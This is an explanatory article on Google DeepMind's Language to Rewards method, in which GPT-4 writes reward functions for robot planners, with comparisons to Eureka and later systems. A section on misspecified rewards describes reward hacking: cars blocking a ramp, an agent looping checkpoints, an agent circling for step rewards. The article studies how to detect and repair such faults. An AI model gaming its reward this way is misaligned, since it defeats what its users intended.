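# Language to Rewards: Google DeepMind's 2023 method for having language models write robot reward functions

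## Why put a reward function between words and motors

Language to Rewards (L2R) gets a robot to carry out an instruction in ordinary language, such as "stand upright on two back feet like a human". A large language model turns the instruction into a reward function, a formula that scores what the robot does, and a planning program then searches for the motor commands that earn the highest score. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the method in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*. They posted a preprint in June 2023 and presented the work at the Conference on Robot Learning that November. The conference version adds success rates on a real robot arm and a test of the prompts.

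The method responds to a gap in the text that language models learn from, which is full of descriptions of bodies standing, sitting and rolling over but contains very few motor commands. A command that suits one robot is also useless on another. Yu and colleagues give the example of a robot dog that has to stand on two feet. A language model describes the pose well, with the torso upright over the hind feet and the front legs hanging loosely. To command the pose directly, the model would have to supply twelve joint positions, whose meaning depends on how the robot's builders defined zero. In the convention used for a comparison system, a hip angle of zero puts the upper leg parallel to the torso and pointing backward, and the knee takes only positive values. Yu and colleagues explained this in the prompt and added sample poses, but in one printed attempt at standing upright, the model gave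 the front legs exactly the angles that the prompt lists for standing on all fours.

### From language to robot behavior before June 2023

One approach was to keep the language model from controlling the motors directly. Engineers write or train a library of primitive skills, commands such as "walk" or "close the gripper", and the model only chooses which to call and when. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had the model write those choices as a Python program; four of the paper's eight authors later worked on L2R. The prompt lists the available functions and shows a few instructions with matching code. Given a new instruction, the model writes a program that reads the output of object detectors, does arithmetic and calls the skills. For example, "Move right until you see the apple" becomes a loop that checks the detector and keeps setting a sideways velocity. In simulated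 tabletop tests with unfamiliar objects and instructions, these programs completed 80% of the multi-step tasks, against 64% for a language model that planned in plain sentences.

Programs are also limited to what the library's primitives allow, as Liang and colleagues acknowledged. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt the approach as a baseline for L2R, they gave the robot hand three primitives: going to a position, opening and closing. None of these turns a faucet. One program printed in their paper moves the palm to the faucet handle, closes the hand, reads the faucet's position and lets go without turning the faucet. An engineer could add a primitive for faucets, but that takes expertise or a lot of data, and the next task may need another. The baseline solved half of the test tasks, while L2R solved 90%.

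That ceiling has risen since 2023. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of coding agents for robots by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), describes a system called OpenRUA that supplies almost no primitives. The agent gets a terminal, the robot's standard software interface, documentation and a few starter scripts, and in most episodes it writes its own motion control. With Claude Opus 5, it reaches 99.0% on CaP-Bench, a benchmark for robot programs. Li, Luo and colleagues interpret a primitive library as a substitute for ability the model lacks. On two especially hard sets of tasks from another benchmark, OpenRUA's success rate fell from 72.5% to 24.0% when the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 replaced Opus 5. The bottleneck that Yu and colleagues set out to remove was therefore real, but its size depended on the models available at the time.

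Another option was to train a model on robot data with language labels. Such a model can map an instruction and a camera image straight to actions, with no library in between, but it needs many demonstrations, which are expensive to collect on real robots. It may also fail to generalize. Liang and colleagues tested CLIPort, a system of this sort, trained on 30,000 demonstrations. It completed 79% of the multi-step tasks and 97% of the spatial-reasoning tasks when the objects and instructions were familiar, but practically none when both were unfamiliar. Other groups trained models to output a reward instead of an action and got robots to push objects and open drawers this way, but they still needed many labelled examples.

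In *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), Kwon, Xie and colleagues avoided most of the labeling by using GPT-3 as the judge. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward. After each episode, they gave GPT-3 a description of the task, the user's objective or a few examples of it, and a description of the outcome, then asked whether the outcome met the objective. "Yes" counted as a reward of 1 and "no" as 0. In a game where two agents bargain over books, hats and balls, agents trained this way with three annotated examples of a style such as "stubborn" matched the intended style 80% of the time. The figure was 33% for agents trained with a reward model learned from the same three examples, and 84% for agents trained with the true reward. The learned reward model needed hundreds more examples to label behavior as accurately as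 GPT-3.

Having a language model judge behavior throughout training is expensive because it requires many queries. Kwon and colleagues ran into this problem even with simple games. One game consisted of a single offer that the agent accepted or rejected, and training ran for 10,000 steps. Citing limited resources, they collected GPT-3's verdicts on 50 offers in batches, saved them and reused them as the reward. Stored verdicts would not help much with a robot, because its movements never repeat exactly. Somebody would also have to describe each movement in text before the model could judge it, and a yes-or-no verdict gives little information about how close a failed attempt came to succeeding.

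### The case for rewards

In L2R, the language model writes the reward function once per instruction. The planner can then evaluate that function thousands of times without querying the language model again, and nobody has to collect demonstrations or labels.

Yu and colleagues give two reasons for having the language model write rewards rather than motor commands. First, people usually describe the outcome they want, such as "robot standing up", rather than the mechanics, such as "applying 15 Nm to hip motor". A reward function also describes outcomes, so going from a sentence to a reward should be a shorter step than going from a sentence to torques. Second, a reward can be a sum of separate terms. One term can score the height of the torso, another its tilt, and another the position of a foot, and together they describe a complex pose. A user who dislikes one aspect of the result can have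 that term changed and keep the rest. Yu and Xia (2023), in a blog post also titled *Language to rewards for robotic skill synthesis*, add that a reward is easier to interpret than a stream of motor commands.

Engineers who write rewards for walking or grasping robots rely on long experience, and Yu and Xia report that language models with only general training could not produce a reward for a specific robot unaided. L2R therefore has the model fill in targets for reward terms that engineers have already prepared. This still requires some expert work, but far less than writing a primitive for every skill.

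### State, action, reward and horizon

A few definitions make the planner's job exact. The *state* s is a full description of the robot and its surroundings at one instant: where the torso is, how each joint is bent, how fast everything is moving, where the apple lies. The *action* a is the set of commands that goes to the motors at that instant. The *reward function* R(s, a) turns a state and an action into a single number, and higher is better. The *horizon* H is the number of time steps over which the planner looks ahead. From the current state s₀, it searches for the sequence of actions that makes the following total as large as possible:

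J = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ), summed over t = 0, 1, …, H

Where chance affects what happens next, J is the average of this total over the possible outcomes.

A simple reward for a robot dog might be minus the gap, in meters, between its torso height and a target of 0.65. Over four time steps, one plan raises the torso steadily through heights of 0.30, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55, for a total reward of −0.95. A second plan, a hop, has heights of 0.30, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30, for a total of −1.10. A planner that compared only the next step would choose the hop, which is closer to the target after the first move but scores worse over all four steps. L2R's actual rewards combine several such gaps, each with its own weight.

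### Model predictive control

L2R finds good actions by model predictive control (MPC), which means planning a short stretch ahead and replanning all the time. The "model" in the name is a model of the world, here a physics simulator called MuJoCo, and has nothing to do with the language model. One cycle runs as follows:

1. The controller takes in the current state of the robot and its surroundings.
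2. It picks up the plan left over from the previous cycle, as a starting point.
3. It simulates variations on that plan over the next H steps, scores them with the reward function and adopts an improved plan.
4. The robot carries out the action due now, and the cycle starts again from wherever it has ended up.

Each planning cycle revises the later steps of the previous plan. If the robot slips or the simulated friction is slightly off, the next plan starts from the actual situation, so the error does not build up.

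L2R does this with MuJoCo MPC (MJPC), an open-source program that Howell, Gileadi and colleagues released with *Predictive Sampling* (2022), six months before the L2R preprint. Three of that paper's six authors also worked on L2R. *Predictive Sampling* compares this kind of planning to surfing rather than climbing a mountain, because each cycle starts with a reasonable plan and has to improve it only a little, while the problem keeps changing as the robot moves. The drawback is that the planner ignores anything beyond its horizon, which was 23 to 35 steps in the paper's timing tests. A robot dog whose target lies behind a long wall may press against the wall forever, because walking around it lowers the score for longer than the horizon lasts.

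MJPC offers several ways to carry out the third step of the cycle, and L2R uses two of them.

*Predictive sampling* is the simpler method. The planner makes several copies of the current plan and adds random noise to each. It simulates the noisy copies and the original, adds up the rewards for each, and keeps the plan with the highest total. Ten simulated plans per cycle can be enough. Howell and colleagues included the method mainly as a teaching example and were surprised to find it competitive with established algorithms. L2R uses it for the robot arm and hand.

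*iLQG*, short for iterative linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, simulates the current plan and computes derivatives at every time step, which show how a small change in the state or the action would alter the next state and the score. It uses these derivatives to build a simplified version of the problem, with straight-line dynamics and a bowl-shaped cost, that it can solve exactly. Working backward from the end of the horizon, it finds the best adjustment to each action and a rule for correcting the action if the robot drifts off course. It then simulates the adjusted plan with corrections of different sizes and keeps the best. L2R uses iLQG for the four-legged robot. Because the calculation requires smooth scores, L2R's reward formula allows only terms with well-behaved derivatives.

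The two robots use different planners because of how they make contact with things. When a finger is two centimeters from an apple, a tiny change in the finger's path doesn't move the apple. The derivative of the apple's height is therefore zero, and a planner that relies on derivatives can get stuck because it can't tell that reaching further would help. A random variation in the path may happen to touch the apple and change the score. A robot dog usually has its feet on the ground already, so small changes in force have small, immediate effects on the torso, and a planner can use the derivatives to improve the motion. Balance also requires finely coordinated forces, which a handful of random guesses will seldom find. Legs make and break contact too, so the robots differ only in degree. Yu and colleagues justify the choice in one sentence, citing Howell and colleagues' finding that planners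 like iLQG produce smoother and more accurate motion, while random sampling copes better with abrupt changes in the score. They do not compare the two planners on their own tasks.

Reinforcement learning could have taken MJPC's place in the system. It would use the reward function to train a controller over many simulated episodes, and the trained controller would then need little computation to run. But a new reward generally requires new training, and the user finds out only afterward whether the reward was any good. MJPC updates its plan in 1 to 20 milliseconds, so when the reward changes, the robot on the screen begins to move differently with the next plan. Li and colleagues draw the same contrast with Eureka, another system in which a language model writes rewards. Eureka trains a controller for every candidate reward, whereas the effect of an L2R reward is visible within the same episode.

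This speed lets the user correct the robot through conversation. In one demonstration by Yu and colleagues, the robot dog stood up on its hind legs and the user asked for a moonwalk. On the first attempt, the robot moved backward but swung its feet the wrong way. The user explained that in a moonwalk the feet swing as if the robot were walking forward, and the next reward reversed the swing. Nobody had to foresee the misunderstanding, because the user could see it on the screen. The method does depend on a simulator that matches the robot and a good estimate of the state at every moment. The simulator provides that estimate directly, but a real arm needs cameras and object detectors to produce it.

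Howell and colleagues had already considered having a high-level agent set the cost function (a reward with its sign reversed) while predictive control works out the movements. L2R uses GPT-4 as that agent.

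## From an instruction to a reward to a motion

Engineers fix the shape of L2R's reward function in advance, and GPT-4 fills in the numbers. Yu and colleagues write the function as

R(s, a) = −Σ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ)), summed over the terms i

Each residual term rᵢ measures the gap from a target ψᵢ, such as the torso's height minus its desired height. The norm nᵢ turns the gap into a penalty that is zero when the gap is zero and positive otherwise; L2R squares the gap. The weight wᵢ determines how much the term counts. Because of the minus sign, the best possible reward is zero. *Predictive Sampling* defines the cost that the planner minimizes as the same sum without the minus sign, so MJPC can use a reward in this form directly.

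The robot dog has 20 residual terms. Eight concern the torso: its position on the floor, height, heading, pitch (nose up or down), roll (tilt to the side), forward speed, sideways speed and turning speed. The other twelve are the forward, sideways and vertical positions of the four feet. A foot's target can also follow a rhythm, which makes the robot step. The arm and hand have five kinds of term: the distance between two things, an object's horizontal position, its height, its orientation, and how far a drawer or faucet is open.

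The engineers also chose a default weight for each term to give all terms about the same magnitude. Yu and colleagues write in the main text that the language model adjusts both targets and weights, but according to their appendix, it can only set targets and switch a term off by setting its weight to zero. The functions in the published prompts have no weight argument, so GPT-4 cannot, for example, make height count twice as much as tilt.

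Limiting GPT-4 to prepared terms also helps the user, as Yu and colleagues explain in their blog post. If the model wrote a reward from scratch, the user would have to understand the code to correct it.

### The two prompts

The Reward Translator, the language-model half of L2R, calls GPT-4 twice with different prompts. The first call, the Motion Descriptor, turns the user's instruction into a plain-language description of the motion. The second, the Reward Coder, turns that description into a short Python program.

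The Motion Descriptor's prompt is essentially a form. Some slots take a number and have a default, such as 0.3 meters for torso height. Others offer a choice, for example between facing a compass direction and turning at a certain speed. The form for the robot dog always covers the torso's tilt, height, heading and travel. It also has 17 optional lines for the position of each foot, its stepping rhythm and the timing between the legs.

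Twelve rules follow. Several are about how GPT-4 fills in the form. It must use an optional line only if the motion needs it, and it must not add anything that isn't in the form. Other rules supply facts about the robot. Its torso is about 0.3 meters high when it stands on all fours and 0.65 meters when it stands upright, and a foot at a height of 0.0 meters is touching the ground. GPT-4 must also assume that the robot can do anything and that a controller will keep it balanced, presumably so that it doesn't make a hard request easier.

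The prompt contains no example of an instruction paired with its completed form. Yu and colleagues rely on GPT-4's existing knowledge of how bodies move, but the rule about torso height supplies part of the answer to one test task, standing on two feet.

The Reward Coder's prompt lists the functions that the model may call and explains each argument. For the dog, one function sets the torso's targets, another positions a foot, a third makes a foot step, and the last sends the reward to the planner for a given number of seconds. One sample program shows the format. It puts the torso 0.1 meters off the ground, tilted 15 degrees to one side and turning slowly, a pose that isn't useful for any of the tests. Seven rules forbid invented functions and extra software libraries and require the model to end with the command that runs the plan. One rule bans the value "None", Python's way of leaving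 something blank, but the function descriptions require it in places, and the published programs follow the descriptions.

Yu and colleagues split the job because GPT-4 could write reasonable rewards directly for simple tasks but often failed on tasks that required more reasoning. It was good at describing complex motions, so they had it write a description first. They liken this to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The description is also easier for users to read than code.

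### Standing up on two feet

One test instruction was "Make the robot stand upright on two back feet like a human". Yu and colleagues print three of the resulting programs, which all have the same main targets: a torso height of 0.65 meters, a pitch of 90 degrees, the front feet at 0.65 meters and the back feet at 0. One program omits the final command that runs the plan, despite the reminder in the prompt.

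The default weights can be used to estimate roughly how the planner would score different poses. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from the paper. They use squared gaps, with angles in radians. Foot height is measured from the ground, whereas the paper gives foot positions in the robot's "local space". Terms not shown are set to zero. In the halfway pose, the torso is 0.45 meters high and pitched at 45 degrees, with the front feet at 0.30 meters.

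| Term | Weight | Target | Penalty on all fours | Penalty halfway up | Penalty in target pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torso height | 1.0 | 0.65 m | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Torso pitch | 0.6 | 90° | 1.48 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Both front feet | 2.0 each | 0.65 m | 1.69 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Total | | | 3.29 | 0.90 | 0 |

On all fours, the torso is level and 0.3 meters high, so the height gap is 0.35 meters and its square about 0.12. The pitch gap is 90 degrees, or 1.57 radians, which gives 0.6 × 1.57² = 1.48. Each front foot adds 2 × 0.65² = 0.845. The penalty falls steadily as the robot rises, so the planner scores a half-finished attempt as an improvement. Most of the penalty comes from the torso's pitch and the front feet, and very little from the torso's height. The weights are fixed, so GPT-4 could change that balance only by choosing different targets or dropping a term.

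### Correcting the reward in conversation

The moonwalk demonstration began with the same standing pose. The user then told the robot that it didn't have to keep its front paws at a certain height. The next program left out the two lines for the front feet, so the planner could move those legs freely, for instance to keep the robot balanced.

The code also shows what went wrong in the first moonwalk. GPT-4 set the torso's forward speed to −0.2 meters per second, which is backward travel. It had the back feet step alternately, once every two seconds each, and set their swing to −0.2, which by the prompt's convention makes the feet look as if they are walking backward too. Along with the explanation of a moonwalk, the user asked for a speed of 0.5 meters per second. In the corrected program, the torso's speed is −0.5 and the swing of both back feet is +0.2. Nothing else changed. (The simulated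 motors were unrealistically strong, according to the notes to the released code, Google DeepMind's *language to reward 2023*.)

The correction was easy because the engineers had given the torso's speed and the feet's swing separate slots on the form. If the form had offered only "walk forward" and "walk backward", explaining a moonwalk would not have helped.

The method is less suited to tasks with several stages, because a reward in L2R has no way to change its targets partway through. In a second demonstration by Yu and colleagues, the arm put an apple in a drawer, and the user supplied the order of events in four instructions:

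1. "Open the drawer" produced a reward for having the palm near the handle and the drawer open.
2. Asked to put the apple inside, GPT-4 wrote a new reward that brought the palm to the apple and the apple to the center of the drawer. It repeated the term for an open drawer, since the program cleared the previous reward.
3. To release the apple, the program used just one term, which drew the palm to its resting position.
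4. For closing the drawer, it sent the palm back to the handle and set the drawer's target to closed.

For the second instruction, the user also told the system to assume the drawer was on the floor, so that the robot would not have to lift the apple.

### The tests on 17 tasks

Yu and colleagues tested L2R in simulation on 17 tasks, nine for the robot dog and eight for an arm with a five-fingered hand. The dog has 12 joints, and the arm and hand together have 27 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. The dog's tasks included sitting, rolling over, spinning and lifting a paw. The hand had to touch, lift, move, turn upright and flip objects, lift two at once, turn on a faucet and open a drawer. The task list in the conference version adds three gaits for the dog (trotting, pacing and bounding), but the text still gives the totals as nine dog tasks and 17 overall.

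Some instructions required background knowledge. For "It's late in the afternoon, make the robot head towards the sunset", GPT-4 had to infer the direction. In the program on Yu and colleagues' website, it set the heading to π, which means west in the prompt, and had the dog walk that way with diagonally opposite legs moving together. Other instructions closely match a single line of the form. "I want the robot to roll by 180 degrees" requires little more than entering 180 in the slot for roll. The same team wrote the forms and the tasks, so the results show how well GPT-4 translates requests that the form can express, but are much weaker evidence of how it handles other requests.

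The criteria for the hand were mostly precise. A lifted object had to stay above 0.4 meters for one second, and the faucet had to turn by 90 degrees. The criteria for the dog were looser. Spinning, for example, required "a fast turning speed", without specifying a number.

L2R succeeded on 90% of tasks, against 50% for the Code as Policies baseline. L2R's success rate was clearly higher on 11 of the 17 tasks and similar on the other six. Code as Policies did well when a skill already covered the task, as with touching an object, or when its prompt contained something very similar. For example, it succeeded at sitting down, and its prompt included the joint angles for that pose.

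For each task and method, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten programs and ran each one 50 times. This helps distinguish translation mistakes from planner failures. The reward is identical in all 50 runs of a program, so if 30 succeed and 20 fail, the planning caused the difference. If one program succeeds almost every time and another for the same task never does, the planner can evidently do the task and the other program's reward is at fault. If all ten programs do badly, either the translation or the planner could be responsible. Given a suitable reward, the planner succeeded nearly every time on most tasks, but it was less consistent at standing on two feet and at setting a banana upright.

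Yu and colleagues also plot a pass rate, the share of tasks that a system solves if it may write N programs for each and keep the best. They took the measure from research on code generation. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, counted a programming problem as solved if any of k programs passed its tests. If c of n generated programs are correct, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one of them is

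pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. Suppose three of ten reward programs work. One program chosen at random then succeeds 30% of the time, but a set of five contains a working one 92% of the time. Chen and colleagues' model, Codex, solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100.

A high pass rate for large N is useful only if someone can pick out the program that works. Chen and colleagues describe an "oracle" that makes this selection knowing the tests in advance. An L2R user could choose by watching the simulation, but would have to watch several attempts, and on a real robot a bad attempt can break something. Yu and colleagues do not specify the N for their 90% figure. The results for single programs therefore better indicate what a user gets on the first try, and they vary a good deal from task to task.

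### What the descriptions and rules contribute

Yu and colleagues tested whether the Motion Descriptor was necessary by removing it and having the Reward Coder work directly from the user's instruction. The shortened system solved fewer tasks. When asked to open a drawer, it often wrote a reward for the drawer being open but none for moving the hand to the handle. Both of its published programs for the faucet have the same flaw. Every plan earns the same reward until the hand happens to touch the handle, so the reward can't guide the planner there.

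The full system avoids this mistake largely because the first line of the engineers' form requires GPT-4 to name something for the palm to move close to. For a drawer, the obvious choice is the handle.

The standing task shows a similar effect. One program written without the Motion Descriptor sets the torso height to 0.6 meters and the front feet to 0.3 meters but leaves the pitch at zero, as if the whole dog should float level above the ground. With the same simplified arithmetic as before, the penalty is 0.45 for staying on all fours and 1.97 for standing upright, so this reward favors not standing up. The fact that an upright robot has a vertical body and a torso height of 0.65 meters is in the Motion Descriptor's rules but not in the Reward Coder's prompt. Removing the Motion Descriptor therefore took away facts about the robot and a compulsory reminder as well as a reasoning step, and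 the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A single prompt containing all of this material would have been a more informative comparison.

In the other ablation, which appears only in the conference version, Yu and colleagues removed every rule except the one on output format from one or both prompts. The full prompts did best, and one prompt depended more on its rules than the other. The paper calls that prompt the "Motion Controller", but this is its name for the planner, which has no prompt. The numbers of the rules they kept match the dog's two prompts and suggest that the paper means the Reward Coder. Its rules probably matter more because a program that calls a nonexistent function will not run, while a wordy description may still contain the right values.

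### Fixed terms or free-form code

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that fixed terms make the system more stable but less flexible, and that every new type of robot needs a new form. Four months after the L2R preprint, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) introduced *Eureka*, which gives GPT-4 the simulator's source code and lets it write any reward function. On 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts 83% of the time.

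Ma and colleagues also built a version of L2R for these tasks, with forms modeled on the originals and, where possible, reward terms taken from the experts' own functions. It performed about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, but much worse on tasks with many joints to control. They credit the difference to Eureka's free-form code. However, Eureka also had more chances to get the reward right. Each run had five rounds, and in each round Eureka wrote 16 rewards and trained a robot with each. Between rounds, it gave GPT-4 a summary of how training had gone with the best reward so that GPT-4 could improve on it. L2R got 16 rewards per run and no such feedback. Ma and colleagues also trained every robot by reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't test L2R's combination of simple rewards with a fast planner.

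Researchers are still experimenting with what the model should write. *Objectives as Policies* (2026) has models that process both images and text write cost programs for tasks involving a lot of contact. *Language Movement Primitives* (2026) uses no explicit reward and instead has the model set the weights of movement primitives, which are adjustable templates for a robot's path. On 31 real-world tabletop tasks, this system scored 54%, against 35% for the best alternative tested. The gap widened to 30 points when users could give up to three rounds of corrections in ordinary language.

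## How a written reward misses what the user meant

A reward function is misspecified when the behavior that earns the most reward is not the behavior its author wanted. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give a precise definition. Let r be the reward that captures everything the person wants, which nobody can write down in full, and let r̂ be the reward that somebody actually wrote. Let π* be the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) under r, and π̂ the best policy under r̂. If J(π) is the total that a policy earns under the true reward r, then r̂ is misspecified when

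J(π̂) < J(π*)

In one test problem, a fleet of self-driving cars earns reward for a high average speed on a highway. The cars learn to block the on-ramp so other cars can't merge.

By this definition, a reward is not misspecified just because the planner fails to find the behavior that scores highest. The L2R program that rewarded an open drawer but left out the handle had this problem: its best behavior does open the drawer, but the planner had no way to find it. The program that rewarded a dog for standing up with a level torso was misspecified, and even a perfect planner would not have fixed it.

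Experts get rewards wrong too. Ma and colleagues cite a survey by Booth and colleagues in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal. L2R may solve this problem or just move it elsewhere.

### What the fixed terms prevent and what they leave out

L2R does prevent some mistakes. GPT-4 supplies much of what a user leaves unsaid, such as that a dog standing like a human has its front feet in the air. A user who reads the motion description can catch a misunderstanding without knowing any code. Every term in the reward is a penalty that falls to zero at its target, so the robot can't collect points by repeating an action. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention a racing agent that did this, looping through checkpoints for points and never finishing the race.

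The planner can do anything that no reward term penalizes. None of the robot dog's 20 terms covers effort, jerkiness or bumping into things, and none of the robot hand's terms covers how roughly it treats an object. If the user cares about any of these, L2R gets them right only by chance.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge two kinds of request that don't fit their method. The first is a quality that is hard to put into words, such as "walk gracefully". They suggest letting users show a video of what they want. But even if a user described graceful walking very well, the template GPT-4 fills in would have no field for smoothness. The second is a goal that changes over time, which they say would require a new prompt.

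### The extra term for the real arm

The omissions began to matter when Yu and colleagues moved from simulation to a real arm on a mobile base. For "Lift the apple", the reward had terms for bringing the gripper to the apple and for raising the apple to a height of 0.5. In simulation, the planner sometimes met such targets with fast, dexterous maneuvers that no current hardware could perform. Anyone who asks a robot to lift an apple assumes it will use a motion it is capable of, but the reward did not include that requirement.

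The engineers therefore wrote another term by hand, and the programs for the real arm include it as an extra line. It has five parts:

1. **Gripper speed.** The gripper's velocity counts as a penalty once it exceeds 0.3. This part has a multiplier of 3, by far the largest.
2. **Joint speed.** The joints' velocity counts once it exceeds 0.7.
3. **Object speed.** Any movement of the object counts, with a small multiplier of 0.05.
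4. **Matching speeds.** When the gripper is within 0.1 of the object, any difference between their velocities counts, with a multiplier of 0.1. Together with the third part, this discourages tossing or spinning the object in the hand.
5. **Opening and closing.** The gripper should be open when it is more than 0.1 from the object and closed when it is nearer. The multiplier is 0.4.

The paper gives no units for these limits, but meters and radians per second seem likely. The printed formula also adds velocities of different kinds, so it is probably shorthand for separate penalties. The first two parts switch on abruptly. For example, the first part is zero at a gripper speed of 0.29 and 0.93 at a speed of 0.31. Predictive sampling, which L2R uses for manipulation, can handle such jumps.

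The speed limits can be blamed on the simulator rather than the reward, because the planner would not have proposed impossible motions if the simulator had modeled the arm's limits accurately. But the fifth part describes how to grasp, which is the kind of ready-made knowledge L2R was supposed to make unnecessary. It also brings its own assumptions, and would work against a request to push the apple with an open hand.

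The planner also needs the position of everything in the scene. F-VLM, a detector that can look for objects by name, first outlines the object in the camera image. The system then takes the matching points from a depth scan and discards those that probably belong to the background. It fits the smallest rectangle around the remaining points as seen from above, then uses the highest and lowest points to extend it into a box. The simulator treats this box as the object. A printed marker called an AprilTag gives the table's position and tilt.

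Yu and colleagues tried three tasks ten times each. The arm picked up an apple in 70% of the tries and a Rubik's cube in 70%, and it opened the middle drawer of a cabinet in 80%. They also demonstrated pushing objects but reported no success rate for it. With only ten tries, seven successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%. They do not break down the failures, so the detector, the reward or the planner could be responsible. They also report no success rates without the extra term, so its contribution is unknown.

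The robot dog was tested only in simulation, and the gap between simulation and reality is probably larger for it. The moonwalk relied on overpowered motors in an older model of the robot, and according to Google DeepMind's notes to the code, the released model can't moonwalk. It's unclear from the notes whether the tests on the 17 tasks also used the older model. This matters most for standing on two feet, which also takes a lot of strength. The moonwalk conversation is still good evidence that GPT-4 can revise a reward when a user corrects it, but not that a real robot could do what the reward describes.

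### Letting the model write the whole reward

If a reward lacks a needed term, an obvious solution is to let the model invent terms, as Eureka does. Eureka's extra rounds of feedback don't fully explain its lead over L2R, because it was already ahead after the first round, when each system had written 16 rewards without feedback.

Two of the L2R rewards that Ma and colleagues print help explain why. For a humanoid robot that had to run as fast as possible, L2R set a torso height of 1.1, a speed of 3.6 and a heading toward the target. This reward scored 0.0 on a scale where 0 is the result of training on the success measure alone and 1 is the result of training on the human experts' reward. The speed term penalizes any gap from 3.6, so running faster than that lowers the reward. The robot may have failed for other reasons, but penalizing any gap from a fixed speed is a poor way to express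 "as fast as possible".

The other example is a task in which two hands pour water from a kettle into a bucket. L2R's reward consisted of six distances to minimize, including the distance between the kettle's handle and the bucket's handle, and none of its terms involved tilting the kettle. L2R succeeded 7% of the time.

The comparison still doesn't settle whether free-form code is better for a system like L2R. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison was hard, because L2R depends on manual work and they had to decide how much of it to do. For example, they weighted all terms equally, whereas Yu and colleagues had chosen a weight for each. They also used reinforcement learning settings that the benchmarks' designers had tuned to suit the experts' rewards. A planner that looks ahead in a simulator can often work with a cruder reward than a robot that learns by trial and error can,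 so L2R might have done better with its own planner.

Unlike L2R, Eureka requires a success measure, written in advance, to pick the best reward in each round. For the kettle task, this measure only checks whether the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, so a robot could pass without pouring any water. Even a very effective search over rewards can therefore repeat a mistake someone made earlier in defining success.

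The search also produces rewards that are harder to check by reading. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards, and a few that performed much better than the experts' were negatively correlated with them. Each run took up to a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, far too slow for a user to correct a robot in conversation.

Ma and colleagues tried replacing the success measure with a person, who watched a simulated humanoid run and described in everyday language what to change. GPT-4 rewrote the reward after each comment. Twenty students from outside the research then compared videos of this robot and one trained with the best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the robot trained with human comments, although it ran a bit slower. "Running with a natural gait" is very close to "walking gracefully", so such requests may be achievable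 when the model can write new reward terms and a person can react to the result.

*Text2Reward*, from the same period, also has a language model write reward code, and revises it in response to human feedback. *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a baseline for a system that doesn't need that feedback. In the newer system, GPT-4o breaks a task into stages and writes a separate reward for each stage that involves difficult contact, which is one way around L2R's fixed targets. After training, Gemini 1.5 Pro analyzes videos of the robot and suggests changes to the reward. On four simulated manipulation tasks, the system succeeded 93.73% of the time on average, better than with expert-designed rewards. Gemini can detect that a robot dropped something, but, like GPT-4o, it has only the task description to show what the user wants, so the revised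 reward may still miss anything the user forgot to mention.

### Finding and repairing faulty rewards

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines how free-form rewards go wrong, mostly in grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares to find keys, open doors and reach a goal. The language model wrote extra rewards to guide the agent toward success, and two faults kept recurring.

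The first problem was reward flooding, in which small rewards for every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One program gave the agent 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time. The second problem was misreading the interface, such as confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. These misreadings disappeared when the prompt described the interface completely.

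L2R already has some protection against both faults. Its penalties rule out this kind of flooding, and its prompts describe the interface in detail.

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair faulty rewards automatically. After a short training run, their system looked for warning signs, such as a high average reward combined with a success rate below 20%. It then gave the model a diagnosis and asked for a revision, up to three times. On DoorKey-8×8, where the agent must find a key and unlock a door on an eight-by-eight grid, the success rates were:

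| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No extra reward | 2.3% |
| Model's first attempt | 58.3% |
| Revised with success and reward figures only | 68.6% |
| Revised with figures and a general list of common faults | 87.6% |
| Revised with figures, the list and a specific diagnosis | 97.6% |
| Written by hand | 100.0% |

The general list seems to account for much of the improvement, although with ten runs per condition the differences between neighboring rows are uncertain. In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues gave three language models the complete interface description and the list of faults from the start, then compared their first attempts with revised rewards on two tasks. Revision changed the success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The test was too small to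 rule out a useful effect, but a good prompt may prevent many of the mistakes that a repair system would otherwise have to fix. That is encouraging for L2R, whose designers put most of their effort into the prompts.

The repair system was less reliable outside the grid worlds. Two simulated running and hopping tasks had no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero. As a result, the system reported reward hacking in every round, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. Wang and colleagues fixed the false alarm, but the revised rewards still brought no reliable improvement. L2R has no built-in measure of success either, so it relies on the user to notice problems.

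Even a sound reward may be unhelpful at the wrong stage of training. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, trained a simulated arm to open a cabinet. Training on the reward closest to the real task gave a final success rate of 2.2%, while starting with an easier reward and switching after a short warm-up gave 16.3%. With rewards written by language models, the best schedule varied between sets of candidate rewards. This problem arises mainly in reinforcement learning, where an agent may need different guidance as it becomes more skilled. L2R's planner does not learn, so it does not go through these stages.

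### Asking the user to compare instead of describe

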